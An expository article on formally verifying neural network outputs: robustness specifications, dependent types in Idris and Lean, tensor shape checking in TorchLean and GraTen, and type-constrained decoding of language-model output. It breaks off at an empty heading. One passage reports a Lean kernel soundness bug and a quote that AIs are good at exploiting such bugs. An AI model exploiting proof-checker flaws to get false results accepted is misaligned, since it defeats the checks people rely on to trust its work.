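# Formal verification of neural network outputs and its limits for continuous functions

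## Types, proofs and neural networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or a piece of hardware meets its specification, a precise statement of the required behaviour. A computer usually checks the proof. Unlike testing, which tries a program on some inputs, a proof covers every input that the specification mentions. Engineers developed these methods for programs that people write line by line. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, but the network still carries out a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, so in principle the same methods apply to it.

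### A network as a function

A feed-forward network, the simplest kind of neural network, passes a list of real numbers through a series of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a layer by a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function f. The layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b). The expression Ax + b is an affine map, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Training chooses the weights and biases. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the network is a composition of functions. Without activation functions between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single affine map.

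The most common activation function in verification work is ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Bollig gives a ReLU network small enough to work through with a pencil. It has two inputs, three neurons in the middle and one output, and it computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

For the input (3, 2), the affine step gives 1, 2 and −2. ReLU turns these into 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. For (2, 5), the affine step gives −3, 5 and −5, ReLU turns these into 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) always equals x₂, so the output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. This algebra is a small formal verification because it proves that the network computes the maximum of any two real numbers, not just the pairs tested here.

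Bollig then keeps the structure but changes the weights. The new network returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), all close to the maximum of each pair. Testing only those inputs would miss the error at (−5, −5), where all three middle neurons return 0 and only the output bias is left, so the network returns 0.07 instead of −5.

Both networks are continuous functions. A function is continuous if, at every input and for every positive tolerance, there is some distance such that moving the input by less than that distance changes the output by less than the tolerance. Sums and products are continuous, ReLU has a corner at 0 but no jump, and a composition of continuous functions is continuous. The output is also continuous in the weights. In Ax + b the entries of A multiply the entries of x, so a small change to a weight changes the output only slightly. If the weights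 are fixed, the output of a ReLU network is an affine function of the input wherever the same neurons are active. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes such a network as a continuous piecewise linear function. The maximum has two affine pieces, x₁ and x₂, which meet along the line where the inputs are equal.

Other activation functions are smooth. The sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Softmax takes a whole vector of scores, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 1 become roughly 0.73 and 0.27. Classifiers often end with softmax because its output has the form of a probability distribution over the labels.

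A classifier turns a distribution into a label by applying argmax, which returns the position of the largest score (Bollig breaks ties by taking the lowest position). Argmax is the step that is not continuous. Scores of 0.501 and 0.499 give label 1, but changing each score by 0.002, to 0.499 and 0.501, gives label 2. The label jumps because there is no label between 1 and 2.

### Specifications and robustness

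Continuity guarantees that some safe distance exists around each input, but it puts no figure on that distance. The function 1000x is perfectly continuous, and a change of 0.001 in its input moves its output by 1. Robustness supplies the figure. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call a network f robust around an input x̂ if

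for every x, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where the bars measure distance and ε and δ are small constants. For a classifier the condition usually concerns the label instead: every input within ε of a given image must receive the same argmax as that image. Robustness in this sense means that small changes to an input do not change the predicted label.

Neural networks often fail to be robust. Cordeiro and colleagues trace the interest in robustness to a finding by Szegedy and colleagues that imperceptible changes to an image's pixels could change the decisions of even the most accurate networks. Those networks were continuous, but their outputs moved too far over a distance too small for people to see. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the definition covers inputs that are in no data set, so somebody has to write the requirement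 down.

Such requirements tend to have the same form. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair of conditions, Φ on the input and Ψ on the output, and the verification problem as whether every input that satisfies Φ produces an output that satisfies Ψ. For robustness, Φ confines the input to a small region around one image and Ψ requires the original label to keep the highest score. Engineers can also base conditions on knowledge of the task. For example, one of the oldest benchmarks in the field is a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and one of its nine original properties forbids it to advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

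### Types that mention values

Programming languages have a much older way to rule out errors before a program runs. Every expression gets a type, such as natural number or string, and a type checker rejects combinations that do not fit, such as a string where a function expects a number. Ordinary types are coarse: "list of strings" covers both an empty list and a list of a million strings, so a checker using this type cannot detect a missing element.

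A dependent type is a type that depends on a value. The textbook example is Vect n a, the type of lists of exactly n elements of type a. The programming language Idris builds natural numbers from zero (written Z) and a successor operation (S k is k + 1). The empty list, Nil, has type Vect Z a, and adding an element to the front of a list of type Vect k a, with the operator ::, gives a list of type Vect (S k) a. These are the only ways to make such a list, so the number in the type always matches the number of elements. The proof assistant Lean has the same construction, and Lean's *Indexed Families* stresses that using an empty list where the program needs one of length 3 is an ordinary type mismatch, even though 0 and 3 are not themselves types.

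Functions on such lists must account for length. Here is the function that appends one list to another, as it stands in Idris' *Data.Vect*, the language's standard library for these lists, apart from some names and brackets:

```idris
(++) : Vect m a -> Vect n a -> Vect (m + n) a
(++) Nil       ys = ys
(++) (x :: xs) ys = x :: (xs ++ ys)
```

The top line gives the function's type, which takes lists of lengths m and n and returns a list of length m + n. The type checker goes through the two cases below it. If the left-hand list is empty, then m is 0 and the result must have length 0 + n, which computes to n, the length of ys. Otherwise m is k + 1 for some k, and xs has length k. By the declared type, xs ++ ys has length k + n, and the extra element in front brings it to (k + 1) + n, as required.

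The *Types and Functions* chapter of the Idris manual includes a broken version of the function that appends two vectors, in which the last line ends in `xs ++ xs` instead of `xs ++ ys`. Idris rejects it without running the program. If `xs` has length k and `ys` has length n, the tail of the result now has length k + k where the type requires k + n, and k need not equal n.

The type check guarantees how many elements the result has, but not which elements they are or what order they are in. For example, the same library contains a function called reverseOnto, which reverses one list and places it in front of another. Given [0, 1] and [10, 11, 12], it returns [12, 11, 10, 0, 1]. Its type is identical to that of append except for the variable names, so the check would not detect the mistake if a programmer used one in place of the other.

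The type Fin n, which is often used with Vect, contains the natural numbers smaller than n. Fin 10 contains 0 to 9, so it would suit the label of a handwritten digit. A lookup function of type Fin n -> Vect n a -> a cannot read past the end of its list, so the program needs no bounds check at run time. Idris Community's *Fin* explains that the function does not need a case for the empty list, because Fin 0 has no members and the function could never be called on one.

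A dependent function has an output type that varies with the value of its input. The function replicate, of type (n : Nat) -> a -> Vect n a, takes a number n and an element and returns a vector of n copies of that element. It returns a Vect 4 a when n is 4 and a Vect 7 a when n is 7.

The length of a list is sometimes unknown in advance. For example, a filter that keeps only the elements passing some test may return all of them or none. Its result is a dependent pair, which is a value together with a second value whose type depends on the first. Idris writes the type as `(p ** Vect p b)`, a number p with a list of length p, and `(2 ** [3, 4])` is one of its members. Code that receives such a pair can rely on the list having length p, but the size of p is not known beforehand. According to a note in the standard library on a function similar to filter, the result is never longer than the input,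 but the type does not guarantee this.

### Proofs as terms, and the kernel

The append function was easy to check because Idris could match the lengths by computation alone, but the library's function for merging sorted lists also needs a proof. When one of its inputs is empty, it must return a list of length n + 0, and the list it has is of length n. Idris defines addition by recursion on the left-hand number, so it cannot simplify n + 0 when n is unknown. The programmer has to prove that n + 0 equals n.

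Under the principle of propositions as types, a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a member of that type. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of "for every x, P(x)" is a dependent function, which takes an x and returns a proof of P for that x. As Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains, Lean checks that an expression t proves a statement p by checking that t has type p. Programs, specifications and proofs are all written in the same language.

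The robustness of a classifier fits this mould. In outline it is the type

(x : Image) -> Near x x₀ -> label (net x) = label (net x₀),

a function that takes any image x and a proof that x lies near x₀, and returns a proof that both get the same label. Cordeiro and colleagues describe robustness in similar terms, as a refinement type, meaning a type restricted by a condition. Writing the type down takes one line. Producing a member of it is another matter, and for a network of realistic size nobody would attempt it by hand. The checker confirms a proof that someone or something else has found.

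Proof assistants, the programs in which people write and check such proofs, include a good deal of automation for finding them. A small core called the kernel checks every finished proof, so a bug in the automation may prevent it from finding a proof but cannot get a wrong one accepted. Lean's kernel, for example, does nothing except check proof terms.

Verification therefore depends on a correct kernel, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel was found to have a bug. On 25 July a repository appeared with a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. Lean (2026) released a fix on 28 July. The kernel had skipped part of its type checking for one unusual family of data types, which let a malicious program prove anything. Nanoda did not have this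 bug, but it had an unrelated one, and a single proof could exploit both. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Such errors remain rare, and a kernel is still far smaller than the software around it, so there is much less code to trust.

Even with a sound kernel, readers also have to check that the formal statement means what was intended. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which reports a large verification project in Lean, gives the example of a faulty definition of integer multiplication. The kernel would still accept theorems about it, but those theorems would be about some other operation.

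### Form, values and rightness

Bollig's two small networks illustrate the difference between properties that types can guarantee and properties that depend on learned weights. Both networks take two real numbers and return one, as does every network with the same structure. This is an invariant, meaning that it holds for every input and every choice of weights, so a checker can establish it from the program text before training begins. Another invariant is that softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1, at least in exact arithmetic. Whether a network computes the maximum, however, depends on its weights. Robustness around a given image usually does too, so a proof of it no longer applies after someone retrains the network.

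Three questions about an output therefore need separate answers. Take a classifier that reads handwritten digits.

- **What form does the output have?** It is a vector of ten numbers, or a label of type Fin 10. Types handle this well.
- **What values can it take?** One might ask whether the score for "7" stays highest under every small change to a certain image. The answer depends on the weights and takes numerical reasoning about the trained network.
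- **Are those values right for the task?** The image may really show a 1, in which case the network is robustly wrong.

Bollig observes that verifying that a classifier recognises dogs would first require an exact definition of when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could write one would probably not need the network.

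## Putting a tensor's shape into its type

In machine learning code, the form of an output is mostly its shape. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and its shape is the list of the dimensions' sizes. A vector of ten scores has shape [10]. A batch of 32 colour images, each 64 pixels high and 64 wide, has shape [32, 3, 64, 64], where 3 is the number of colour channels (red, green and blue). Most operations accept only certain combinations of shapes. For example, two matrices can be multiplied only if the left one has as many columns as the right one has rows.

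Shape mistakes are easy to make. Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, multiplies a matrix of "queries" by the transpose of a matrix of "keys". *CheckedShapes*, by Pock, Taruno and Xu, writes this as a short function in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. The function works when both matrices have n rows and d columns. But people often stack b such matrices into one tensor of shape [b, n, d]. PyTorch's transpose then reverses the whole shape to [d, n, b], but the product needs [b, d, n], so the program stops with an error.

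Pock and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Islam and colleagues in which shape errors made up 45% of the bugs observed in code for TensorFlow, another widely used library. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, also cite research that ranks shape errors among the most common bugs in deep learning. These counts include only bugs that somebody noticed, so they probably overrepresent errors that crash a program relative to errors that quietly change its results. A crash can also waste hours or days of training. Hattori, Kobayashi and Sato (2022), in *Gradual Tensor Shape Checking*, describe programs that run for that long and then lose the trained weights to a single shape mismatch.

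PyTorch compares shapes when an operation runs. With dependent types, the comparison can happen before the program starts.

### A tensor as a function from positions

TorchLean, the library that George and colleagues built, lets people define, train and verify neural networks inside Lean. Its shapes come in two forms. A shape is either `scalar`, for a single number, or `dim n s`, for n entries that each have the smaller shape s. The type of tensors has one case for each form:

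```lean
inductive Tensor (α : Type) : Shape → Type where
  | scalar : α → Tensor α .scalar
  | dim    : (Fin n → Tensor α s) → Tensor α (.dim n s)
```

Here α is the type of the individual numbers, and Fin n is again the type of natural numbers smaller than n. A tensor of shape `dim n s` is a function that takes a position from Fin n and returns a tensor of shape s. For example, a 2 × 3 matrix has shape `dim 2 (dim 3 scalar)`. Applying the matrix to row 1 gives a function on Fin 3, and applying that function to column 2 gives a number. Fin 3 contains only 0, 1 and 2, so a lookup cannot go past the last column.

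*Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, TorchLean's current overview, abbreviates the type of a 2-by-3 matrix of floats to `Tensor Float [2, 3]`. If a programmer declares a vector of length 2 but gives it three numbers, the file does not compile.

Defining tensors as functions suits proofs, which can follow the same two cases, and it doesn't specify how a computer arranges the numbers in memory. In long computations, however, repeated updates build chains of functions that call older functions, so looking up an entry takes longer and longer, according to TorchLean's *Core tensor datatype (Spec.Tensor)*. The library therefore has an operation that rebuilds a tensor as arrays with the same entries. It also has a second encoding, which TorchLean's *TensorArray* describes as a flat array with a proof that its length equals the product of the dimensions. For a 2 × 3 matrix, the proof shows that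 the array has six entries.

### Layers that fit together

A linear layer computes the affine map from the previous section. With m inputs and n outputs, it has a weight matrix W of shape [n, m] and a bias vector b of shape [n], and its i-th output is

bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ, where j runs from 0 to m − 1.

Its type is that of a function from tensors of shape [m] to tensors of shape [n]. TorchLean's overview includes this two-layer network:

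```lean
def model :=
  nn.Sequential![
    nn.linear 2 8,
    nn.op .relu,
    nn.linear 8 1
  ]
```

The first linear layer takes a tensor of shape [2] to one of shape [8]. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so the shape stays [8]. The last layer takes [8] to [1], so the whole network is a function from [2] to [1]. If the last line were `nn.linear 9 1`, Lean would reject the definition, because the layer's input would have shape [9] while the ReLU output has shape [8], and tensors of different shapes have different types. In general, a layer with output shape t can only be followed by a layer with input shape t.

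The sizes are often harder to see than in this example. A convolutional layer slides a small window over an image and computes a few numbers at each position. TorchLean's *Building Models With Layers* works through a 4 × 4 pixel image and a 2 × 2 window that moves one pixel at a time. The window fits in (4 − 2)/1 + 1 = 3 positions in each direction. With three numbers at each position, the layer returns 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 numbers, so a linear layer that follows it must have 27 inputs. If somebody enlarges the window to 3 × 3, it fits in only two positions in each direction, and the layer returns 3 · 2 · 2 = 12 numbers. Leaving the linear layer at 27 inputs then causes a type error.

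The idea is older than TorchLean. In Grenade, a Haskell library from the 2010s, a network's type lists its layers and the shapes between them, and the compiler rejects the network if the layers and shapes are incompatible. Haskell separates types from ordinary values more strictly than Idris or Lean do. Hattori and colleagues point out that shapes in Hasktorch, another Haskell library, are not ordinary values, so it cannot express some programs that calculate a shape from a function's argument. In spidr, an Idris library, the shape in a tensor's type is an ordinary list of numbers.

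TensorType, also written in Idris, extends the idea beyond rectangular arrays. In TorchLean's definition, the positions along a dimension of size n are the numbers from 0 to n − 1. TensorType also allows other sets of positions, such as those in a binary tree, so a tensor can branch like a tree along one dimension and be an ordinary vector along another. Parsed sentences and program code are tree-shaped, and such a type can represent them without padding them to fill a rectangle.

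### Why the guarantee survives training and rounding

The two-layer network has 33 parameters: 16 weights and 8 biases in the first linear layer, and 8 weights and 1 bias in the last. Lean checked the shapes using only the numbers 2, 8 and 1 from the program text, without using any of the parameters.

TorchLean stores a model's parameters separately from its structure, in a list whose type specifies each tensor's shape. A training step takes such a list and returns another of the same type, so it can change the parameters' values but not their shapes. Unlike most robustness proofs, the shape check therefore holds for every set of weights that training could produce.

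The check does not depend on the kind of number either. In the tensor type, α can stand for exact real numbers, floating-point numbers or intervals, and the same network definition works for all of them. Rounding can change an entry's value slightly, but not the number of entries. Even if a calculation overflows and every output is the floating-point value for "not a number", the result still has shape [1]. This invariant is easy to prove because it involves so little of what the network computes.

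The guarantee covers code that Lean has checked. When TorchLean runs on a graphics processor, it passes the arithmetic to external code that the proofs don't cover. In an example from George and colleagues, the routine for multiplying batches of matrices receives plain blocks of memory, with the sizes as separate integers. Similarly, TorchLean can take a PyTorch model, record its operations and check their shapes, but according to its overview, this does not prove that the recorded operations match the Python program.

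### When sizes are formulas

So far every size has been a specific number. TorchLean's *Tensors, Shapes, and DTypes* notes that a model for batches of 8 and a model for batches of 16 have different types unless the batch size is a variable. With variables, the type checker has to compare formulas instead of numbers.

Suppose one function returns a vector of length n + m and the next takes a vector of length m + n. If n is 2 and m is 3, both expressions compute to 5 and the types match. If n and m are unknown, the type checker cannot establish that the lengths are equal by computation alone, as with n + 0 in the previous section, so it rejects the program even though they always are. In TorchLean, the programmer can solve this with an operation that takes a tensor of shape s₁ and a proof that s₁ = s₂, and returns the same tensor with shape s₂ in its type. Lean's library already contains a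 proof that n + m = m + n, but the programmer has to notice where the program needs it and insert it there.

Suwa and Igarashi (2026), in *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types*, give a slightly larger example. A program stacks an m × n matrix B, a k × n matrix C and B again vertically, then multiplies a matrix A by the result. The stack has m + k + m rows. If A's type gives it k + 2m columns, the checker needs a proof that m + k + m = k + 2m. This proof is easy, but a program may need many like it, and a small change to the program can invalidate them. Suwa and Igarashi suspect this is one reason ordinary software projects rarely use dependent types.

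A reshape keeps a tensor's entries but changes its shape, so the old and new shapes must have the same number of entries, which is the product of the dimensions. A tensor of shape [2, 3, 4] has 24 entries, so it can become [3, 2, 4] but not [3, 4], which has only 12. Attention uses a reshape to divide the vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) among several "heads" that work in parallel. It turns shape [seqLen, dModel] into [numHeads, seqLen, headDim]. TorchLean's *Shapes (Spec.Shape)* contains a proof that these shapes have the same number of entries, provided that dModel = numHeads · headDim. If a programmer wants two heads and sets headDim to dModel / 2, this condition holds only when dModel is even, because division of natural numbers rounds down. If dModel is 7, each head gets 3 numbers and one is left over.

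A computer can always determine whether a statement about whole numbers is true if the statement involves only addition and comparison. It can also easily check an identity between products, such as ab = ba, by multiplying out. But no procedure can determine, for every equation with products of unknown whole numbers, whether it has a solution. A tool that tries to handle every reshape will therefore sometimes need help from a person or have to give up.

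Broadcasting complicates the comparison of shapes because it lets programmers combine tensors of different shapes by repeating values where necessary. For instance, PyTorch can add tensors of shapes [5, 3, 1, 10] and [3, 4, 10] to get a tensor of shape [5, 3, 4, 10]. In TorchLean, basic addition accepts only two tensors of the same shape, and broadcasting is a separate step that needs evidence that a tensor's shape can expand to the target shape. Lean searches for this evidence using three rules: equal dimensions match, a dimension of size 1 can stretch to any size, and a new dimension can be added in front. The shape [3, 4, 10] expands to [5, 3, 4, 10] by gaining a 5 in front, and [5, 3, 1, 10] does so by stretching its 1 to a 4.

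Finally, some sizes are unknown until the program runs, such as the length of a file. TorchLean handles these with a function that takes a list of dimensions and a list of numbers. If the count of numbers matches the dimensions, the function returns a tensor with those dimensions in its type, and the type checker's guarantees apply to it from then on. Otherwise, it returns an error message. TorchLean also has a type for tensors that carry their shape as data, much like the dependent pairs of the previous section.

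### Checking once the sizes are known

Suwa and Igarashi avoid the proofs by waiting until the actual sizes are known. They observe that many tensor programs could calculate all their shapes before processing any tensor data, and that this takes very little time. Their language therefore splits a program into two stages. Stage 0 runs at compile time. It takes the sizes, calculates the shapes and generates a program specialised to them. Stage 1 is the generated program, which does the heavy arithmetic.

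For the stacked matrices, the type checker inserts an assertion that m + k + m = k + 2m instead of trying to prove it. An assertion is a test that stops the program if it fails, and stage 0 runs this one with actual numbers. If A has 4 rows, k is 1, m is 2 and n is 3, the assertion compares 2 + 1 + 2 with 1 + 2 · 2. Both are 5, so stage 0 generates code for matrices of sizes 4 × 5, 2 × 3 and 1 × 3. Suwa and Igarashi prove that code generated by stage 0 never contains a shape mismatch if its inputs have the stated sizes. Broadcasting also becomes simple, because an ordinary function can compute the resulting shape from two lists of numbers.

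Each check covers only one choice of sizes. Suppose a programmer mistakenly gives A k + m · m columns instead of k + 2m. When m is 2, the two formulas agree, and stage 0 generates a safe program. The mistake appears only when someone tries a value such as m = 3, and the assertion compares 6 + k with 9 + k. A proof would have exposed it at once. Suwa and Igarashi therefore recommend their method to people who write a particular computation, not as a replacement for proofs in a library that has to work for all sizes. Library developers could still use it for testing, with many randomly chosen sizes.

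They also designed a surface language in which programmers can leave out most of the size arguments and all of the markers that separate the stages. They translated ten example programs into it by hand from OCaml-Torch, which lets OCaml programs use PyTorch, and their prototype could check the shapes in all ten. They expect a typical check to take less than a tenth of a second.

### Leaving some checks in the program

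Hattori and colleagues built GraTen, a tool that proves what it can about tensor shapes and checks the rest with run-time assertions. It uses refinement types, such as the type of tensors whose shape has length 1, and infers them from the program as far as possible. The approach is "gradual" because programmers can start without annotations and add them where inference isn't enough.

One example is a function that takes a number s and a vector. It first applies an operation that divides the vector's length by s, then another that accepts only vectors of length 10. Without any annotations, GraTen infers that the original length divided by s must be 10, and it rejects a call with s = 1 and a vector of length 20. If the programmer adds a shortcut that skips the division when s is 1, the requirement stays the same, because dividing a length by 1 doesn't change it. But GraTen gives the two branches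 different types and cannot combine them, so it loses the information about the length and inserts an assertion just before the last operation. A single annotation from the programmer makes the assertion unnecessary.

Hattori and colleagues tried GraTen on 26 programs from the OCaml-Torch examples, after rewriting parts that the tool did not support. Ten needed neither annotations nor assertions, seven needed only annotations from the programmer, and nine still had some assertions after annotation. One cause was a function that loads a tensor from a file, because nothing in the program determines that tensor's shape. In one program, two annotations removed 38 of 40 assertions, while a translation program with many recursive functions and record types took 34 annotations and still kept three assertions. No program took more than five seconds to check.

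GraTen can also be too lenient. Suppose a programmer transposes a matrix and wrongly annotates the result as having the same shape as the input. GraTen accepts this because the annotation is correct for square matrices. It inserts an assertion that fails only when someone runs the program on a matrix that is not square.

### Existing PyTorch programs

Pock and colleagues had a more ambitious plan to translate PyTorch programs into Lean automatically and use Lean to find the shape errors. As they expected, dependent types made tensor operations easy to specify. Their other hopes, including that Lean could verify combinations of operations automatically, were not met.

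The first problem was matrix multiplication. PyTorch accepts stacks of matrices with any number of leading dimensions, as long as these agree. In Lean notation, where ++ joins two lists, the operation takes tensors of shapes v ++ [m, n] and v ++ [n, d] and returns one of shape v ++ [m, d]. Given the shapes [3, 2, 4] and [3, 4, 5], a person can see that v is [3], m is 2, n is 4 and d is 5. Lean can compute v ++ [m, n] when v is given, but its type checker does not work backwards from the result to v, so it rejected the multiplication.

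Pock and colleagues then changed the type so that each multiplication came with a separate proof that suitable v, m, n and d exist, and they tried to automate these proofs with aesop, Lean's main tool for automatic proof search. Aesop failed even for two plain matrices of shapes [2, 3] and [3, 4]. In this case v is the empty list, and the proof needs only the fact that joining the empty list to [2, 3] gives [2, 3], which was available to aesop.

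Pock and colleagues concluded that type checking is the wrong approach for such programs. They favour tools that analyse a whole program at once and track the actual shapes that reach each operation, as Lagouvardos and colleagues had proposed for TensorFlow in 2020. Their own verifier remained unfinished. The obstacle was that PyTorch programs do not specify v, so the verifier has to find it. They note that this difficulty goes away if each operation has a fixed number of dimensions. TorchLean, in the version its guide describes, avoids the difficulty by having the programmer state the leading dimensions when creating a linear layer, so Lean does not have to search for them. Dependent types can handle these operations well when people write programs with the types in mind, but that is of little help with the large amount of existing Python code.

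### Errors that keep the shape

In the attention function at the start of this section, PyTorch's transpose turned [b, n, d] into [d, n, b], and the program crashed. If b, n and d are all 64, the reversed shape is the same as the correct one, so the program runs. But it multiplies the queries of one item in the batch by keys from other items, and the results are meaningless. No shape checker can detect this error, because every shape is correct.

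Many errors leave a tensor's shape unchanged, so checking its type doesn't catch them. Hattori and colleagues mention programs that confuse the height and width of square images, which causes no crash but makes the network perform worse. TorchLean has readable names for common shapes, such as one for images with arguments called "channels", "height" and "width", but these are only abbreviations for lists of sizes, so a 32 × 32 image has the same type after someone swaps its rows and columns.

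Reshaping and transposing are also easy to confuse. Both can turn the 2 × 3 matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) into a 3 × 2 matrix. The reshape has rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), while the transpose has rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6).

George and colleagues give an example with broadcasting. A classifier processes B inputs at once and returns a B × C matrix of scores, with one row per input and one column per label. It then adds a bias vector with one entry per label, so entry j belongs in column j. Broadcasting along the wrong dimension adds entry i to every score in row i. If B equals C, the result has the right shape either way. The broadcasting rules in TorchLean's documentation permit this mistake because a vector of length n can fill an n × n matrix in both directions. The vector can gain a new dimension in front, so that it is repeated as every row, or its existing dimension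 can index the rows, so that each entry is repeated across its own row.

Another of their examples concerns the mask in a language model. During training, the model has to predict each token from the ones before it, so it must not look ahead. George and colleagues write attention as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V,

where Q, K and V are matrices calculated from the text, and the mask M is an n × n matrix for a text of n tokens. M usually contains 0 wherever one token may draw on another and −∞ wherever it may not, since softmax turns −∞ into a weight of 0. The transpose of M has the same shape, but it lets each token draw only on itself and on later tokens. The model could then simply copy the token it is supposed to predict. A mask full of zeros has the right shape too.

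A proof can still rule out this error for all weights. It has to show that the output at each position stays the same when the tokens after it change. This property is an invariant, as shape is, and George and colleagues use conditions of this sort to detect faulty masks. But it does not follow from the shapes, so someone has to identify, state and prove it.

An invariant holds for every set of weights, including useless ones, so it can't show that training has worked. The two-layer network already has its final type, a function from shape [2] to shape [1], before training, when its 33 parameters are arbitrary starting values. A network with all 33 parameters set to 0 also has this type, but it returns 0 for every input. In TorchLean's example, the training data give 1.8 as the correct output for (1, 1).

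## Guaranteeing the length and form of generated text and code

A TorchLean programmer specifies the shape of a network's output, or at least a formula for it, before the network runs. The length of generated text isn't known in advance, because a language model produces one token at a time and stops when it draws a special end marker. The result is a dependent pair consisting of a number n and a list of n tokens. Every output has this type, even gibberish, so a program that needs a list of three names, a database query or well-typed code has to impose a richer type on the text.

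### Checking afterwards or blocking on the way

The simplest method is to let the model finish and then run a parser or compiler on the text. If the check fails, the program prompts the model again, perhaps including the error message. This works with any model, including those available only over the internet, and it uses the programming language's own compiler. But it doesn't guarantee that any attempt will pass. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model builds on its early mistakes, so everything it writes after the first fatal error may be wasted.

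Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the required form. For this it needs a test that works on unfinished text. Let L be the set of acceptable outputs. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, define the prefix language of L as

Lᵖ = {s : there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L}.

An ordinary compiler cannot test for membership of Lᵖ, because it rejects almost any program that stops halfway. Given a separate prefix check, the loop runs as follows:

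1. Start with an empty text s.
2. Run the model on the prompt and s to get a probability for every token.
3. Draw a token t.
4. If t is the end marker, accept it only if s is already in L. Otherwise accept t only if s followed by t is in Lᵖ.
5. If the check rejects t, set its probability to 0, rescale the others so that they add up to 1, and return to step 3.
6. If t is the end marker, return s. Otherwise add t to s and return to step 2.

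Many systems instead test the whole vocabulary at each step and mask all the invalid tokens at once. This produces the same probabilities but may take longer. With Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, Mündler and colleagues found that the first token drawn passed their check 99.4% of the time. When they tested the whole vocabulary at every step, every problem exceeded their five-minute limit.

The loop needs access to the model's token probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide. But some of these services have built-in constrained decoding for JSON, a common data format.

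### A list of exactly three items

Suppose a program asks for the colours of a country's flag and expects a list of three. For simplicity, let each colour, bracket and comma be a single token, so that the prefix check only has to count tokens.

| Text so far | Tokens that pass the check |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `[` |
| `[` | any colour |
| `[blue` | `,` |
| `[blue,` | any colour |
| `[blue, white` | `,` |
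| `[blue, white,` | any colour |
| `[blue, white, red` | `]` |
| `[blue, white, red]` | the end marker |

The flag is France's. After `[blue, white`, the model might give the closing bracket a probability of 0.6, the comma 0.3 and all other tokens 0.1 together. Without the constraint, the list would probably end there with two items. The check rejects the bracket because the list must have three. It rejects the other tokens too, so the comma's probability rises from 0.3 to 1. A parser can turn the finished text into a value of type Vect 3 String, and the rest of the program can rely on its length. The same method works for any length n set at run time, if the count starts at n.

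The Polish flag is white and red, but under the same constraint the model cannot return `[white, red]`. It has to add a third colour, even if it gives every candidate negligible probability. The French flag does have three colours, but the wrong answer `[blue, blue, blue]` would still pass every check.

### What the loop guarantees

The guarantee follows by induction. The empty text is in Lᵖ if L has any members. Each accepted token keeps the text in Lᵖ, and the loop returns a text only if it is in L. The loop always has a token it can accept, because a text in Lᵖ has a continuation by definition and the vocabulary contains all the common characters as single tokens.

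Generation can still run forever, though. The colours example always stops because every accepted text has exactly seven tokens before the end marker. In real JSON, the items are strings of any length, so the third string could keep growing even though it could be closed at each step. In practice, programs stop the model after a certain time or number of tokens, which may leave the list unfinished. Limiting the length of each string would solve the problem here. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that masking guarantees neither termination nor semantic correctness.

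### From grammars to types

The counting check enforces a simple grammar. Similar tools handle context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets and most of the syntax of a programming language. But syntax is a small part of what can go wrong. In Mündler and colleagues' tests on TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, 6% of compilation errors on average were syntax errors, and the other 94% came from the type checker.

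Many of those errors depend on something earlier in the program, such as which variables exist. A context-free grammar can require a name in a certain place, but it cannot require that the program has already declared that name. Zhang and colleagues had a model write 90 database queries under a grammar that allowed any column name, and all 90 used a column that did not exist. Their system rebuilds the grammar during generation so that it contains only the names available at that point, including those the model has already declared. What can come later then depends on earlier values, much as in a dependent pair. In their tests on SQL, the standard language for database queries, the share of queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%.

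Checking types requires more than a list of names. Mündler and colleagues give the example of a TypeScript function in which `num` is a number and the text so far ends in `parseInt(num`. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is correct syntax but doesn't compile because `parseInt` expects a string. The text before that continuation can still be completed correctly, because `num.toString()` is a string. A prefix check has to discover that such a continuation exists.

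Their check does this in two steps. It first collects the types that the unfinished expression could have without any further operations. If the program has declared a number `x` and a string `xy`, an expression that so far reads `x` could be either a number or a string. The check then searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From `number`, looking up the member `toString` leads to `() => string`, the type of functions that take no arguments and return a string. Calling that function leads to `string`, the goal, so the check accepts `.toString`.

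The graph can be infinite because every value in TypeScript has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns a value of the same type. From `string`, the search can reach `() => string`, then `() => () => string`, and so on. To make sure the search ends, Mündler and colleagues skip most types that are more complicated than both the starting type and the goal. The search is sound because every path it finds is real, but it is incomplete because it can miss a path and reject text that the model could have completed.

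### Type inhabitation

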